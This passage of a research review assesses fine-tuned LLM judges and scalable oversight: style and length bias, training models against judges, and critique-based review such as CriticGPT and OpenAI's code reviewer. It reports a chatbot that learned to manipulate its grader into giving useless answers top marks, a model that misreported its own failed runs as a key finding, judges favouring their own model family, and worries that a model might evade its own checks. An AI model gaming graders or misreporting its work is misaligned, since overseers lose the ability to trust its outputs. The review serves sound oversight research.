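All three judges trained on solutions from older models did worse on solutions from newer ones, by 1.6 to 5.5 points. But the untrained models' accuracy also fell, by 2.7 to 4.7 points, so the newer models' mistakes are probably harder to spot. To measure the effect of outdated training, we have to compare judges on the same newer solutions, where those trained on newer solutions scored 4.3 to 7.0 points higher than those trained on older ones. The outdated judges were still much better than untrained ones.

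Continued training recovered about half of this loss for the Llama judge, a sixth for Mistral 24B and none for Ministral. Retraining from scratch gave accuracies about four points higher than continued training for all three judges, although Singh and colleagues write that it has almost no advantage for Mistral 24B and Ministral. The comparison somewhat favours retraining, because the retrained judges went through the newer solutions three times and the continued ones only once. When Singh and colleagues let the judges move further from their starting point during continued training, Ministral and Mistral 24B ended up worse on newer solutions than they had been before it.

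A judge updated on newer models' solutions still grades older models' solutions nearly as well. On the older solutions, judges trained on newer solutions scored between 2.3 points below and 0.7 points above judges trained on older solutions. A developer can therefore usually replace an old judge instead of keeping it to grade older models.

Unfamiliar problems lowered scores more than unfamiliar models did. The Mistral 24B judge trained on newer solutions scored 79.1% on fresh solutions to problems from its training data, but 69.7% on problems it had not seen. The untrained model did equally well on both sets of problems, so the familiar ones weren't easier. The judge may have learned the final answers to the training problems. A test that uses new solutions to those same problems will make a judge look better than it is. Singh and colleagues found the same patterns on a second dataset, made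 up of multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, though most of the drops were smaller.

The format of the task can matter even more. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) tested four fine-tuned judges on one another's test sets. Each came close to GPT-4 in the format it was trained on, such as pairwise comparison, but did much worse in other formats. All four were trained on single exchanges and were also well behind GPT-4 on longer conversations. Those judges are old, but the test is still worth running and takes little effort.

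It is a sign of failure if the fine-tuned judge's accuracy drops clearly more than the starting model's on new questions and newer models. A small test could easily miss a loss like those in the table, because the margin of error for a judge that is right 70% of the time is about 5 points with 300 pairs and 2 points with 2,000.

### Style and length

A judge may prefer an answer because it is fluent, long or neatly laid out. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, altered one small chatbot's answers and had GPT-4o-mini compare each version with the same baseline answers. The chatbot's score fell by 13% when they changed an important fact in every answer, by 63% when the answers were shortened as much as possible, and by 96% when a model rewrote them in a sarcastic tone but kept the facts.

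Sarcasm affects every sentence while a false fact may affect only one, and many people would also reject a rude assistant. The experiment therefore shows that tone strongly influenced the judge, but not that it influenced the judge more than it would influence people. Feuer and colleagues also had four judges rate several qualities of each answer along with its overall quality. Across models, the style ratings correlated at 0.999 with the overall ratings, compared with 0.88 for correctness. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each judge gave all its ratings together and its overall judgment may have influenced its style ratings.

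*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested newer judges on pairs of answers that should have been judged ties. In one set, both answers had the same content, but one was plain prose and the other used headings, bullet points and other formatting. In another, one answer was almost three times as long as the other but no better. Each score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

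| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

People may find formatted text easier to read, so Soumik had two annotators compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it 73–97% of the time. The human figure is rough because there were only two annotators, but most of the judges differed from it by a large margin. The results for length varied more. All five judges nearly always preferred a complete answer to one that had been cut off, so they could recognise useful length.

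Soumik found that judges had almost no preference for the first answer, but the two answers in each pair were identical, which makes a tie easy to recognise. With real answers, Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges still favoured the first one. Ten of their twelve judges also chose the longer answer more often than people did. In nine of the twelve cases where a judge compared answers from its own model family with answers from other families, it favoured its own family's.

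These preferences are especially harmful when a judge ranks models, because averaging scores doesn't remove them. If one model always uses headings, a judge that favors headings will raise that model's score every time. Feuer and colleagues thought this kind of effect explained why a small model with wordy, blandly polite answers could outrank GPT-4 on a popular benchmark.

All of these results come from general judges. Fine-tuning could weaken such a preference or strengthen it, since a judge that imitates a teacher's critiques also learns the teacher's preferences. A developer should run the same tests on the fine-tuned judge and on its starting model. Li and colleagues describe a strict version for pairs in which the better answer is known. They pad the worse answer to about twice its length, and the judge passes only if it chooses the better answer both before and after the padding. A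 test of consistency alone would also pass a judge that was wrong both times. On the difficult pairs in their study, the pass rates of seven judges differed by as much as 74 points.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) provides free software that generates such tests. The software reformats, paraphrases or lengthens an answer without changing its quality, and checks that the score stays the same. It also rewrites good answers so that they should fail, and checks that the score changes. None of the four general judges tested was reliable on all four benchmarks. They were less reliable when grading essays from 1 to 6 than when giving yes-or-no verdicts, as one would expect when even a small shift can change the grade. But most tests used only ten examples. The lowest result on the paraphrasing test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40% on the essays, is compatible with a true rate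 from about 12% to 74%.

A shift in scores matters more when the judge has to make finer distinctions. If adding headings raises a score by half a point, the judge can still separate good answers from terrible ones. But if the answers typically differ by 0.3 points, the headings will often decide the result. Rewording tests like those the LMCA researchers ran are therefore most useful when the results include both the size of the shift and the typical gap between answers.

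A judge's preference for style is difficult to remove even when the developer knows about it. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) describes a component trained to help judges of research ideas separate style from content. The component generally made six judges better at recognising substance, but changes in style alone still altered how the ideas were ranked.

### Training another model against the judge

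A judge that passes these tests can still fail when another model learns from its scores, as Ye and Benton's scores-only proxy did. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement with an expert predicts this failure. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b stood in for the expert as the "gold standard". It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the team used these scores to fine-tune Qwen3 models as judges.

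Some judges learned to give only a score, while others learned to write out their reasoning before scoring. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the right one. The judges then supplied the reward for training small chatbots for up to 1,200 steps. Throughout the chatbots' training, gpt-oss-120b also graded their answers to 1,000 separate prompts. The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100.

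| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Result of training against the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Over-optimisation |
| 14B, score only, given criteria by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Over-optimisation |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Over-optimisation |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Very high scores from gpt-oss-120b |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Very high scores from gpt-oss-120b |

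A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b was a poor predictor of how well it worked for training chatbots. The 14B score-only judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the 4B reasoning judge did, but chatbots trained against the 14B judge eventually got nearly perfect scores from it and poor ones from gpt-oss-120b. Larger score-only judges delayed this failure but did not prevent it.

Ye and Benton's experiment left open whether their proxies were robust because they wrote before scoring or because they had learned from the expert's written feedback. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that writing alone isn't enough, since judges that reasoned without having seen gpt-oss-120b's reasoning failed much like the score-only ones. Among judges that had imitated reasoning, longer reasoning led to higher scores from gpt-oss-120b. Judges with about 980 tokens of reasoning did best, followed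 by those with 200 and then those with about 43.

#### How the chatbots exploited the judge

The very high scores were misleading. When Liu and colleagues read roughly 100 answers from one of the most successful chatbots, based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it no longer did what users asked. It had learned to write text that got the judge, gpt-oss-120b, to give a useless answer top marks. The judge's instructions already warned against attempts to manipulate the score, and adding more specific warnings didn't solve the problem.

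Nobody taught the chatbot to do this. The scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that the chatbot found a successful trick by trial and error and training then reinforced it.

The reasoning judges probably learned gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its standards, so both misgraded the same answers. The score-only judges had weaknesses that gpt-oss-120b didn't share, which is why its scores revealed the problem. A second grader is therefore a good check on a judge only if it has different weaknesses.

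Using a grader from another model family may not help either. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline's, the same Llama chatbot scored 89.6%, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another Llama chatbot, trained against a pairwise reasoning judge, reached 86.2% there. Qwen-based chatbots trained against judges that scored one answer at a time did less well, so the result depends partly on which model is being trained. Newer judges may also be harder to fool than GPT-4.1.

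A developer who plans to use a judge for reward should therefore first try it in a short training run. The clearest sign of failure is that the judge's scores rise while an independent grader's fall. A sudden rise in both is also suspicious, and only people who read the highest-scoring answers can tell whether the improvement is real. The run also has to be long enough, since Liu and colleagues would probably not have seen the trick if they had stopped after 500 steps.

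### Which measurements predict usefulness

Trial runs take a lot of computing time. Liu and colleagues' longest took about five days on eight GPU servers, so it would help to know which quicker measurements predict a trial run's results. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several such measurements with the results of putting judges to use. Its judges were prompted rather than fine-tuned, so the findings may not fully apply to fine-tuned judges.

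The judges, Qwen2.5-3B and gpt-oss-20b, checked answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of weighted criteria for each question. An answer's reward was the total weight of the criteria it met, divided by the total of the positive weights. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first and last, the reward is 7/10. Zhang and colleagues used these rewards to train two small models, then had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

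The study measured accuracy by comparing the judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models. For consistency, it used gpt-oss-120b to check whether each critique supported the judge's verdict. For stability, it tested whether the judge gave the same verdict when asked five times and when told to be stricter or more lenient. The study then changed how the judge worked and recorded how often each measure improved.

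| Change | Accuracy | Consistency | Stability | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | Mixed; lower in all 4 settings with gpt-oss-20b | Lower in 7 of 8 | Higher in 7 of 8 | Better in 10 of 16 |
| Verdict before the critique instead of after it | Best of three formats in 5 of 8 | Higher in 7 of 8 | Least affected by strictness in 7 of 8 | Best of three formats in 12 of 16 |
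| All criteria at once instead of one at a time | Lower in 7 of 8 | Much lower with Qwen2.5-3B, mixed with gpt-oss-20b | Less repeatable in 7 of 8 | Better in only 6 of 16 |

(The third format in the middle comparison was a verdict without a critique.)

A less accurate judge can still provide a better training reward. With gpt-oss-20b, using ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true-or-false verdicts reduced accuracy, but the models trained with ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because ratings separate answers that would tie under a true-or-false verdict, and GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings. Before using a judge for reward, a developer should therefore check how often it gives equal scores to answers from the model to be trained.

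Stability was the only one of the three quality measures that moved in the same direction as the training results for all three changes. But three changes are too few to establish a rule, and a judge that gave every answer the same verdict would be perfectly stable but useless. Many of the differences between trained models were also no larger than the variation between runs. Even if ratings made no difference, they would come out ahead in at least 10 of 16 independent comparisons more than one time in five by chance.

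Giving the verdict before the critique worked better, which is surprising because a judge that writes its critique first can use it to reach the verdict. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it, and the advantage of giving the verdict first was greatest with the smaller judge. Critiques written after the verdict also agree with it more often, as expected, since the judge is then justifying a decision it has already made. Checking for this agreement can expose a muddled judge, but a critique can agree with the verdict and still be wrong, as Mikhailov and colleagues' rationales for wrong verdicts show.

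The same judge can be useful for one task and harmful for another. When Zhang and colleagues used judges to choose the best of several complete answers, the chosen answers scored higher than single answers in every setting, by an average of 7.8 points out of 100 with four answers and 17.2 with forty. Revising an answer once with a judge's feedback also helped in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. But when judges scored Llama 3.1 8B's unfinished answers and decided which ones it should continue, the model did worse on science questions than it did without a judge.

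The gains from choosing and revising are probably larger than a developer would see in practice, because the judge had access to the same criteria as the final grader, and most real questions come without such criteria. The revision tests described earlier, some of which gave the judge no criteria, had much less encouraging results.

No single measurement in these studies is enough to approve a judge for training another model. Low accuracy or frequent ties can rule out a judge with little effort, but approving one requires testing it in its actual use. Lai and colleagues' results suggest that how closely a judge's reasons match trusted ones may be a better predictor than any of Zhang and colleagues' measures, but this check requires trusted reasons to compare with.

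### Checks for each use

The checks a judge needs depend on how its mistakes will affect the results. Random errors mostly average out when the judge ranks models, but when it filters data, each error affects which examples are kept. When it gives feedback, a false objection can make a good answer worse. When its scores are used as reward, the model being trained will tend to exploit the errors that earn it the most reward.

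| Purpose | Checks | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Agreement with people on model averages, including the newest models; tests of formatting, length and preference for related models | A model changes rank when only its style changes |
| Filtering data | Accuracy on single answers to new questions; comparison of the pass mark with experts' decisions; planted errors and padded answers | Padded bad answers pass, or short good ones fail |
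| Giving feedback | Precision and recall against known faults; revisions graded by someone other than the judge | Critiques support their verdicts but revisions don't improve |
| Giving reward | The checks for filtering data; ties among answers to the same question; a trial training run with an independent grader; people reading the highest-scoring answers; new checks as the model improves | The judge's scores rise while independent scores fall, or people find that top-scoring answers are useless |

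## How far such judges can support scalable oversight

All the checks described so far compare a judge with someone who can tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight has to work where nobody can do that unaided. The argument for relying on critiques there has three premises:

1. It is easier to point out a flaw in an answer than to write an answer without flaws.
2. People can check a flaw once a critic has pointed it out, even if they would never have found it themselves.
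3. Critics improve along with the models they check.

If all three are true, each new model is also a better critic, and people can keep supervising models that know more than they do. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI argued for much of this in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues extended the argument to harder tasks in 2024. Their models are long out of date, so each premise also needs newer evidence.

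### Finding flaws and avoiding them

One of Saunders and colleagues' test tasks shows why pointing out a flaw could be easier than producing a correct answer. The model had to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a long formula held. A typical clause was "g is true, or f is false, or d is true". A critic only has to find one clause that fails, and anyone can then confirm the failure by looking up three values.

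Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model could write answers, recognise flawed ones and explain the flaws. The model wrote two answers to a question and then chose between them, either by estimating which was more likely to be flawed or by criticising both. When it criticised both, a person or a program checked each critique, and the answer with the less serious valid objection won. Both methods picked better answers than random choice, except on tasks the model couldn't do at all. The model could therefore find some flaws that it had failed to avoid.

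Whether a model could explain what it detected depended on the task. For summaries and logic formulas, selecting answers using the model's estimates of their quality gave better results than using its critiques, but for addition and reading comprehension it gave worse results. With summaries, the estimates may have relied on a writing style that tended to go with flawed work, so the difference doesn't prove that the model detected specific flaws and left them out of its critiques.

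The premise is weakest when finding a flaw requires knowing what a good answer would contain. This is why judges have much more trouble spotting omissions than invented facts. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change. Criticising it may require answers to economic questions that are as hard to judge as the plan.

### Checking a critique

To test whether people can use critiques, Saunders and colleagues had writers plant a subtle flaw in a summary and record it. Reviewers given eight model critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for reviewers without them. The writers judged 71% of the objections from assisted reviewers to be valid, compared with 73% from unassisted reviewers, so reviewers didn't make many more mistakes with the critiques.

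Even with critiques, reviewers missed more than half of the planted flaws in a task that took at most about ten minutes. People also agreed with one another about 75% of the time when comparing two critiques, no more often than when comparing two answers. If critiques were much easier to judge than answers, we would expect people to agree more often about critiques.

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs, described the bugs and ranked critiques of the altered code. Reinforcement learning then trained CriticGPT to write the kind of critique they ranked highly. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. The human critics had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

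CriticGPT invented problems and nitpicked much more often than people did, so McAleese and colleagues also tested teams in which a contractor started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. The teams' critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented problems. They were more complete than critiques by people working alone, but contained more invented problems.

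The raters who compared these critiques agreed more often because they could read a description of the known bug. Someone overseeing new work would not have that description.

Newer AI critics have impressed better-qualified readers. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a Harvard working paper that compared AI reviews of unpublished research papers with reviews by well-paid experts. Former journal editors, who didn't know which reviews were AI-written, preferred the AI reviews in a large majority of cases. An AI judge did too, but this is weaker evidence because the judge may favor the same qualities as the AI that wrote the reviews. The editors' preference is good evidence that the reviews seemed useful, but a reader can prefer a review without checking its claims.

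*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a collection of worked solutions in which experts have marked the errors, provides a more direct test. In one part, programmers read arguments about whether a program was correct. Every argument reached the right conclusion but gave faulty reasons for it. The programmers identified the fault a colleague had recorded only 26% of the time, and the best model did so 40% of the time. Experts often disagreed about these arguments, so some of the programmers may have found other genuine faults. Even so, the result is worrying for judges trained only on verdicts, because a judge that produced arguments like these would get full marks.

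People may also stop checking when a model argues well. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to roll out a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The participants didn't know this, and they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

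Both options were defensible, so the experts weren't wrong to follow the agent, which was giving advice rather than criticising a finished answer. But they added little judgment independent of the agent's. If a critic's objections are equally persuasive whether or not they are sound, a person's approval isn't much of a check.

### Critics and authors improving together

A critic can improve on any fixed test and still find a smaller share of the errors made by the models of its own generation. Suppose a model makes a serious error in 20% of its answers and its critic finds 60% of those errors, leaving undetected errors in 8% of answers. The next model makes serious errors in only 10% of its answers, but they are subtler, and the new critic finds only 30% of them. Undetected errors remain in 7% of answers, almost as many as before.

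The early studies give only partial evidence. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but still gave more helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries. McAleese and colleagues found that larger critics missed fewer bugs, and estimated that a model without CriticGPT's training would need about 30 times as much pre-training computation to match it. However, they measured this on bugs that people had inserted, not on mistakes made by increasingly strong models.

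#### Code review at OpenAI

The best-documented successor to CriticGPT is a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its programming models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that CriticGPT was built for simpler tasks and wasn't practical to deploy. Most earlier attempts at automated code review showed the model only the changed lines. The new reviewer can read the whole codebase and run programs, which helped it find more critical bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

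It checks every proposed change inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also checking more than 100,000 outside changes a day. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz presents this as scalable oversight in practice, so the finding that no leading company had documented such protocols in production by October 2026 must use a narrower definition.

Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to make a comment only if its expected value is positive:

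value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment on code takes five minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 20. If fixing the bug saves an hour, the comment is worth making when the reviewer is at least 31% sure the bug is real. The threshold rises to 83% if the fix saves only ten minutes, and falls to about 2.5% if it saves 1,000 minutes. But at 2.5%, a programmer could get dozens of false alarms for each real bug and would soon stop reading. OpenAI therefore put precision first and accepted somewhat lower recall. It prefers to catch as many errors as possible in the automated checks it uses in training, where no programmer has to read the false alarms.

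The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both, and also report fewer later bug fixes. These results from real work are encouraging, but authors may act on a harmless suggestion or ignore a correct one, and these response rates don't count bugs that the reviewer misses.

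They also measured recall, using serious issues that people had already confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of these even when it used a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, which supports the idea that finding flaws is easier than avoiding them. But it consistently found more of the known issues in human-written code than in Codex's. Because the known issues came from comments by an earlier OpenAI reviewer, the test would also leave out bugs that OpenAI's reviewers habitually miss.

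The author and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so they should become more capable together. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model has learned to get around its own checks, but acknowledge having no clean way to measure this. They also warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety. A programmer can check the reviewer's comments but has nothing to check when it makes none.

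### What a small expert set leaves out

Training a judge on expert critiques could correct some of a general judge's faults, but only where the experts can judge the work themselves. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. General judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the ratings outperformed leading models by up to 27% and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers.

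This is a strong result for training on expert judgment, though it took 25,139 sets of ratings, far more than a small expert set. The scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own and valued likely truth over novelty. A judge that predicts their ratings well will reproduce those preferences, so it may mark down an unfamiliar idea that turns out to be right. Ye and Benton succeeded with a few thousand gradings, but a stronger model stood in for the expert and its scores were correct by definition, so their result doesn't show whether human experts could supply good enough gradings.

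#### Flaws that nobody found

Experts who mark a judge's critiques, as in *Counsel*, can measure precision, but the figures leave out any flaw that both they and the judge missed. McAleese and colleagues showed that people can miss many flaws. They ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a person had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of those cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got a similarly low rating.

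The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% doesn't depend on flagging. But the experiment shows that one human reviewer can miss serious faults. Most of these answers weren't about code, the subject CriticGPT was trained on.

A method biologists use to estimate how many animals they haven't seen can also estimate how many flaws reviewers have missed, but the estimate is too low when the reviewers have the same blind spots. If one reviewer finds 40 flaws in a set of answers, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20, or 60, assuming the reviewers work independently. They have found 50 different flaws between them, so about ten remain. If the answers also contain 40 flaws that neither reviewer can see, the estimate is still 60, but the true total is 100.

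#### Blind spots that judge and author share

A judge is likely to share blind spots with an author built on the same model or trained on similar data. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes giving leading models tasks from the work of Epoch AI's staff. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A judge with the same blind spot would find the report sound and might praise that finding.

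GPT-6 Astra made this mistake despite being one of the two best models in those tests. A later report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Even the leading models' work therefore needs checking, and a judge built on the same model may miss the same errors.

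A judge may also favour its own model's work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and sometimes increased it. This counts against the hope that models' ability to critique answers will automatically keep pace with their ability to write them. However, a biased model may still notice a fault in its own answer even if it rates the answer too highly, in which case its critique could be more useful than its score.

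The obvious precaution is to use a judge from another developer, or one trained on critiques written by humans rather than by the model it is judging. But separate models can share weaknesses, as gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 seem to have done when both gave the same chatbot high scores.

### Short of time or short of ability

One reply to these worries is that overseers will mostly lack time, not ability. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that the more common situation is an AI that takes too many actions for people to investigate them all, though a person could understand any one of them after a long enough investigation. He thinks people neglect this situation and instead picture an extremely powerful AI whose actions no human could ever understand. On his view, the purpose of oversight methods is to get a better assessment for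 each hour of human work.

OpenAI's code reviewer fits this description. It handles 100,000 outside changes a day, and spending just ten minutes on each would take more than 2,000 programmers working full time. Shlegeris also expects much of the danger to come from early transformative models that aren't much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a harmful action by such a model would escape detection if the whole project's budget went into examining it. The action could easily escape detection with the budget actually available for examining a single action.

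A fine-tuned judge is much more useful when experts can study a small sample of outputs thoroughly, train the judge on their critiques, and later examine a random sample of what it approves. If they examine 300 of 10,000 approved outputs and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that no more than 1% are bad. That still allows up to 100 bad outputs, which may be acceptable for customer-service replies but not for changes to a security system.

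Shlegeris makes an exception for actions so subtle that checking one would cost more than the entire project, which makes the check impossible in practice. Sampling can also fail when the author trains against the judge, because the author may discover a kind of error that the experts' sample didn't contain. The argument also assumes that an expert with enough time reaches an independent judgment. The case of the practitioners who followed their agent's randomly chosen preferences suggests that this assumption can fail when the expert works with an AI throughout.

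Reviews can also be too slow to be practical, even when the project can pay for them. Shlegeris points out that an agent may have to wait while someone reviews a potentially catastrophic action.

### Criticism from a weaker model

Another reply is that a critic doesn't need to understand the whole answer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a weak critic can help by pointing a stronger model in a useful direction, for example by suggesting that it check a boundary case. The stronger model can then use its own knowledge to make the correction. If this works, people could supervise a model that knows more than they do without deciding whether its answers are right.

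In their first experiment, a strong model answered a question, a weaker one criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the critic solved only 40% by itself, but its critiques raised the stronger model's accuracy from 71.7% to 75%, or two more problems. The table gives the results for Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, with a 3.8-billion-parameter model as the critic. The columns for sixteen tries count a question as solved if any of the answers was right.

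| Test | One try, alone | One try, with critique | Sixteen tries, alone | Sixteen tries, with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Following instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |

The gains over sixteen tries are useful only if someone can tell which answer is right. With one try, the gain in science was only 1.5 points. Jin and colleagues also didn't test a strong model that revised its answers without a critique, so part of the improvement may come from the second attempt.

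One of their comparisons supports that suspicion. They looked for critiques that had led the model to change a right answer to a wrong one, and reused one of these for all sixteen tries. On the instruction test, the model still reached 88.0%, keeping about four-fifths of the gain from ordinary critiques. In science, though, the bad critiques removed the whole gain and left accuracy at 83.3%. Misleading critiques therefore seem to do the most damage on difficult factual questions, where an overseer is also least able to recognise them.

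Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model so that it would no longer need the critic. The loss compares the model with a frozen copy of itself that can read the critique:

L = sum over tokens of KL(p(next token | question, answer so far), p₀(next token | question, critique, answer so far))

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. Training therefore pushes the model to write as it would if it were given the critique. After each pass through the data, the improved model writes new answers and the weak critic critiques them.

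Average accuracy on the instruction test rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 science questions it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The peaks overstate the method's gains, because Jin and colleagues selected them using the same questions on which they report the results.

The larger problem is that choosing the critiques required knowing the right answers. A critique was kept only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. The science questions had an answer key, and a program can check the requirements in the instruction test. On a question that nobody can answer, this filter isn't available, so misleading critiques would go into the training data too. The method also improves the strong model without showing the overseer whether to trust any particular answer.

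### Flaws that experts have already marked

A more practical response to the problem of undetected flaws is to test critics on work whose flaws experts have already established. This is the main purpose of *FindTheFlaws*, whose solutions cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. Some of the errors are mistakes that models made on questions chosen to be difficult for them. Experts, or models under expert review, planted the others.

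Recchia and colleagues asked eight models whether each solution was flawed and, if so, what was wrong with it. A Claude model then decided whether the critique described the error the expert had marked. The result measures recall of the marked error, because it counts every flawed solution, including those that a model wrongly approved. The table compares the best model on each set with human experts who did the same task.

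| Material | Errors correctly described, best model | Errors correctly described, experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about programs | 77% | 60% |
| Sentences about US law | 82% | 59% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Sentences about surgery | 82% | 85% |

These figures are much higher than the 40% of human reasons that the best judge recovered on HelpSteer3-Atomic, probably because a definite error is easier to agree on than the reasons for a preference. The experts' low medical figure comes from a single clinician, whereas several clinicians helped write the answer key. For surgery, where the experts' figure is a majority vote of three clinicians, the experts did slightly better than the best model.

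The collection also separates recognising a bad solution from explaining what is wrong with it, a distinction Saunders and colleagues drew in 2022. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at describing the flaw. The best model described 69% of the errors in these solutions. When o3 was given a correct solution alongside the flawed one, its description of the first error matched the expert's 79% of the time. Models therefore still missed errors that they could find with a reference solution, which an overseer of new work doesn't have.

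A developer could use such a collection to test whether training on expert critiques has raised a judge's recall or only made it more cautious. The models that Recchia and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher. The best of the older models already matched or beat the human experts on most of the sets, so newer judges will need harder material, and experts who can still mark it reliably. Recchia and colleagues also warn that the errors in their collection may differ from those of a model that is trying to deceive its overseer. A high score on the collection therefore wouldn't show that a judge can find flaws a model has learned to hide.
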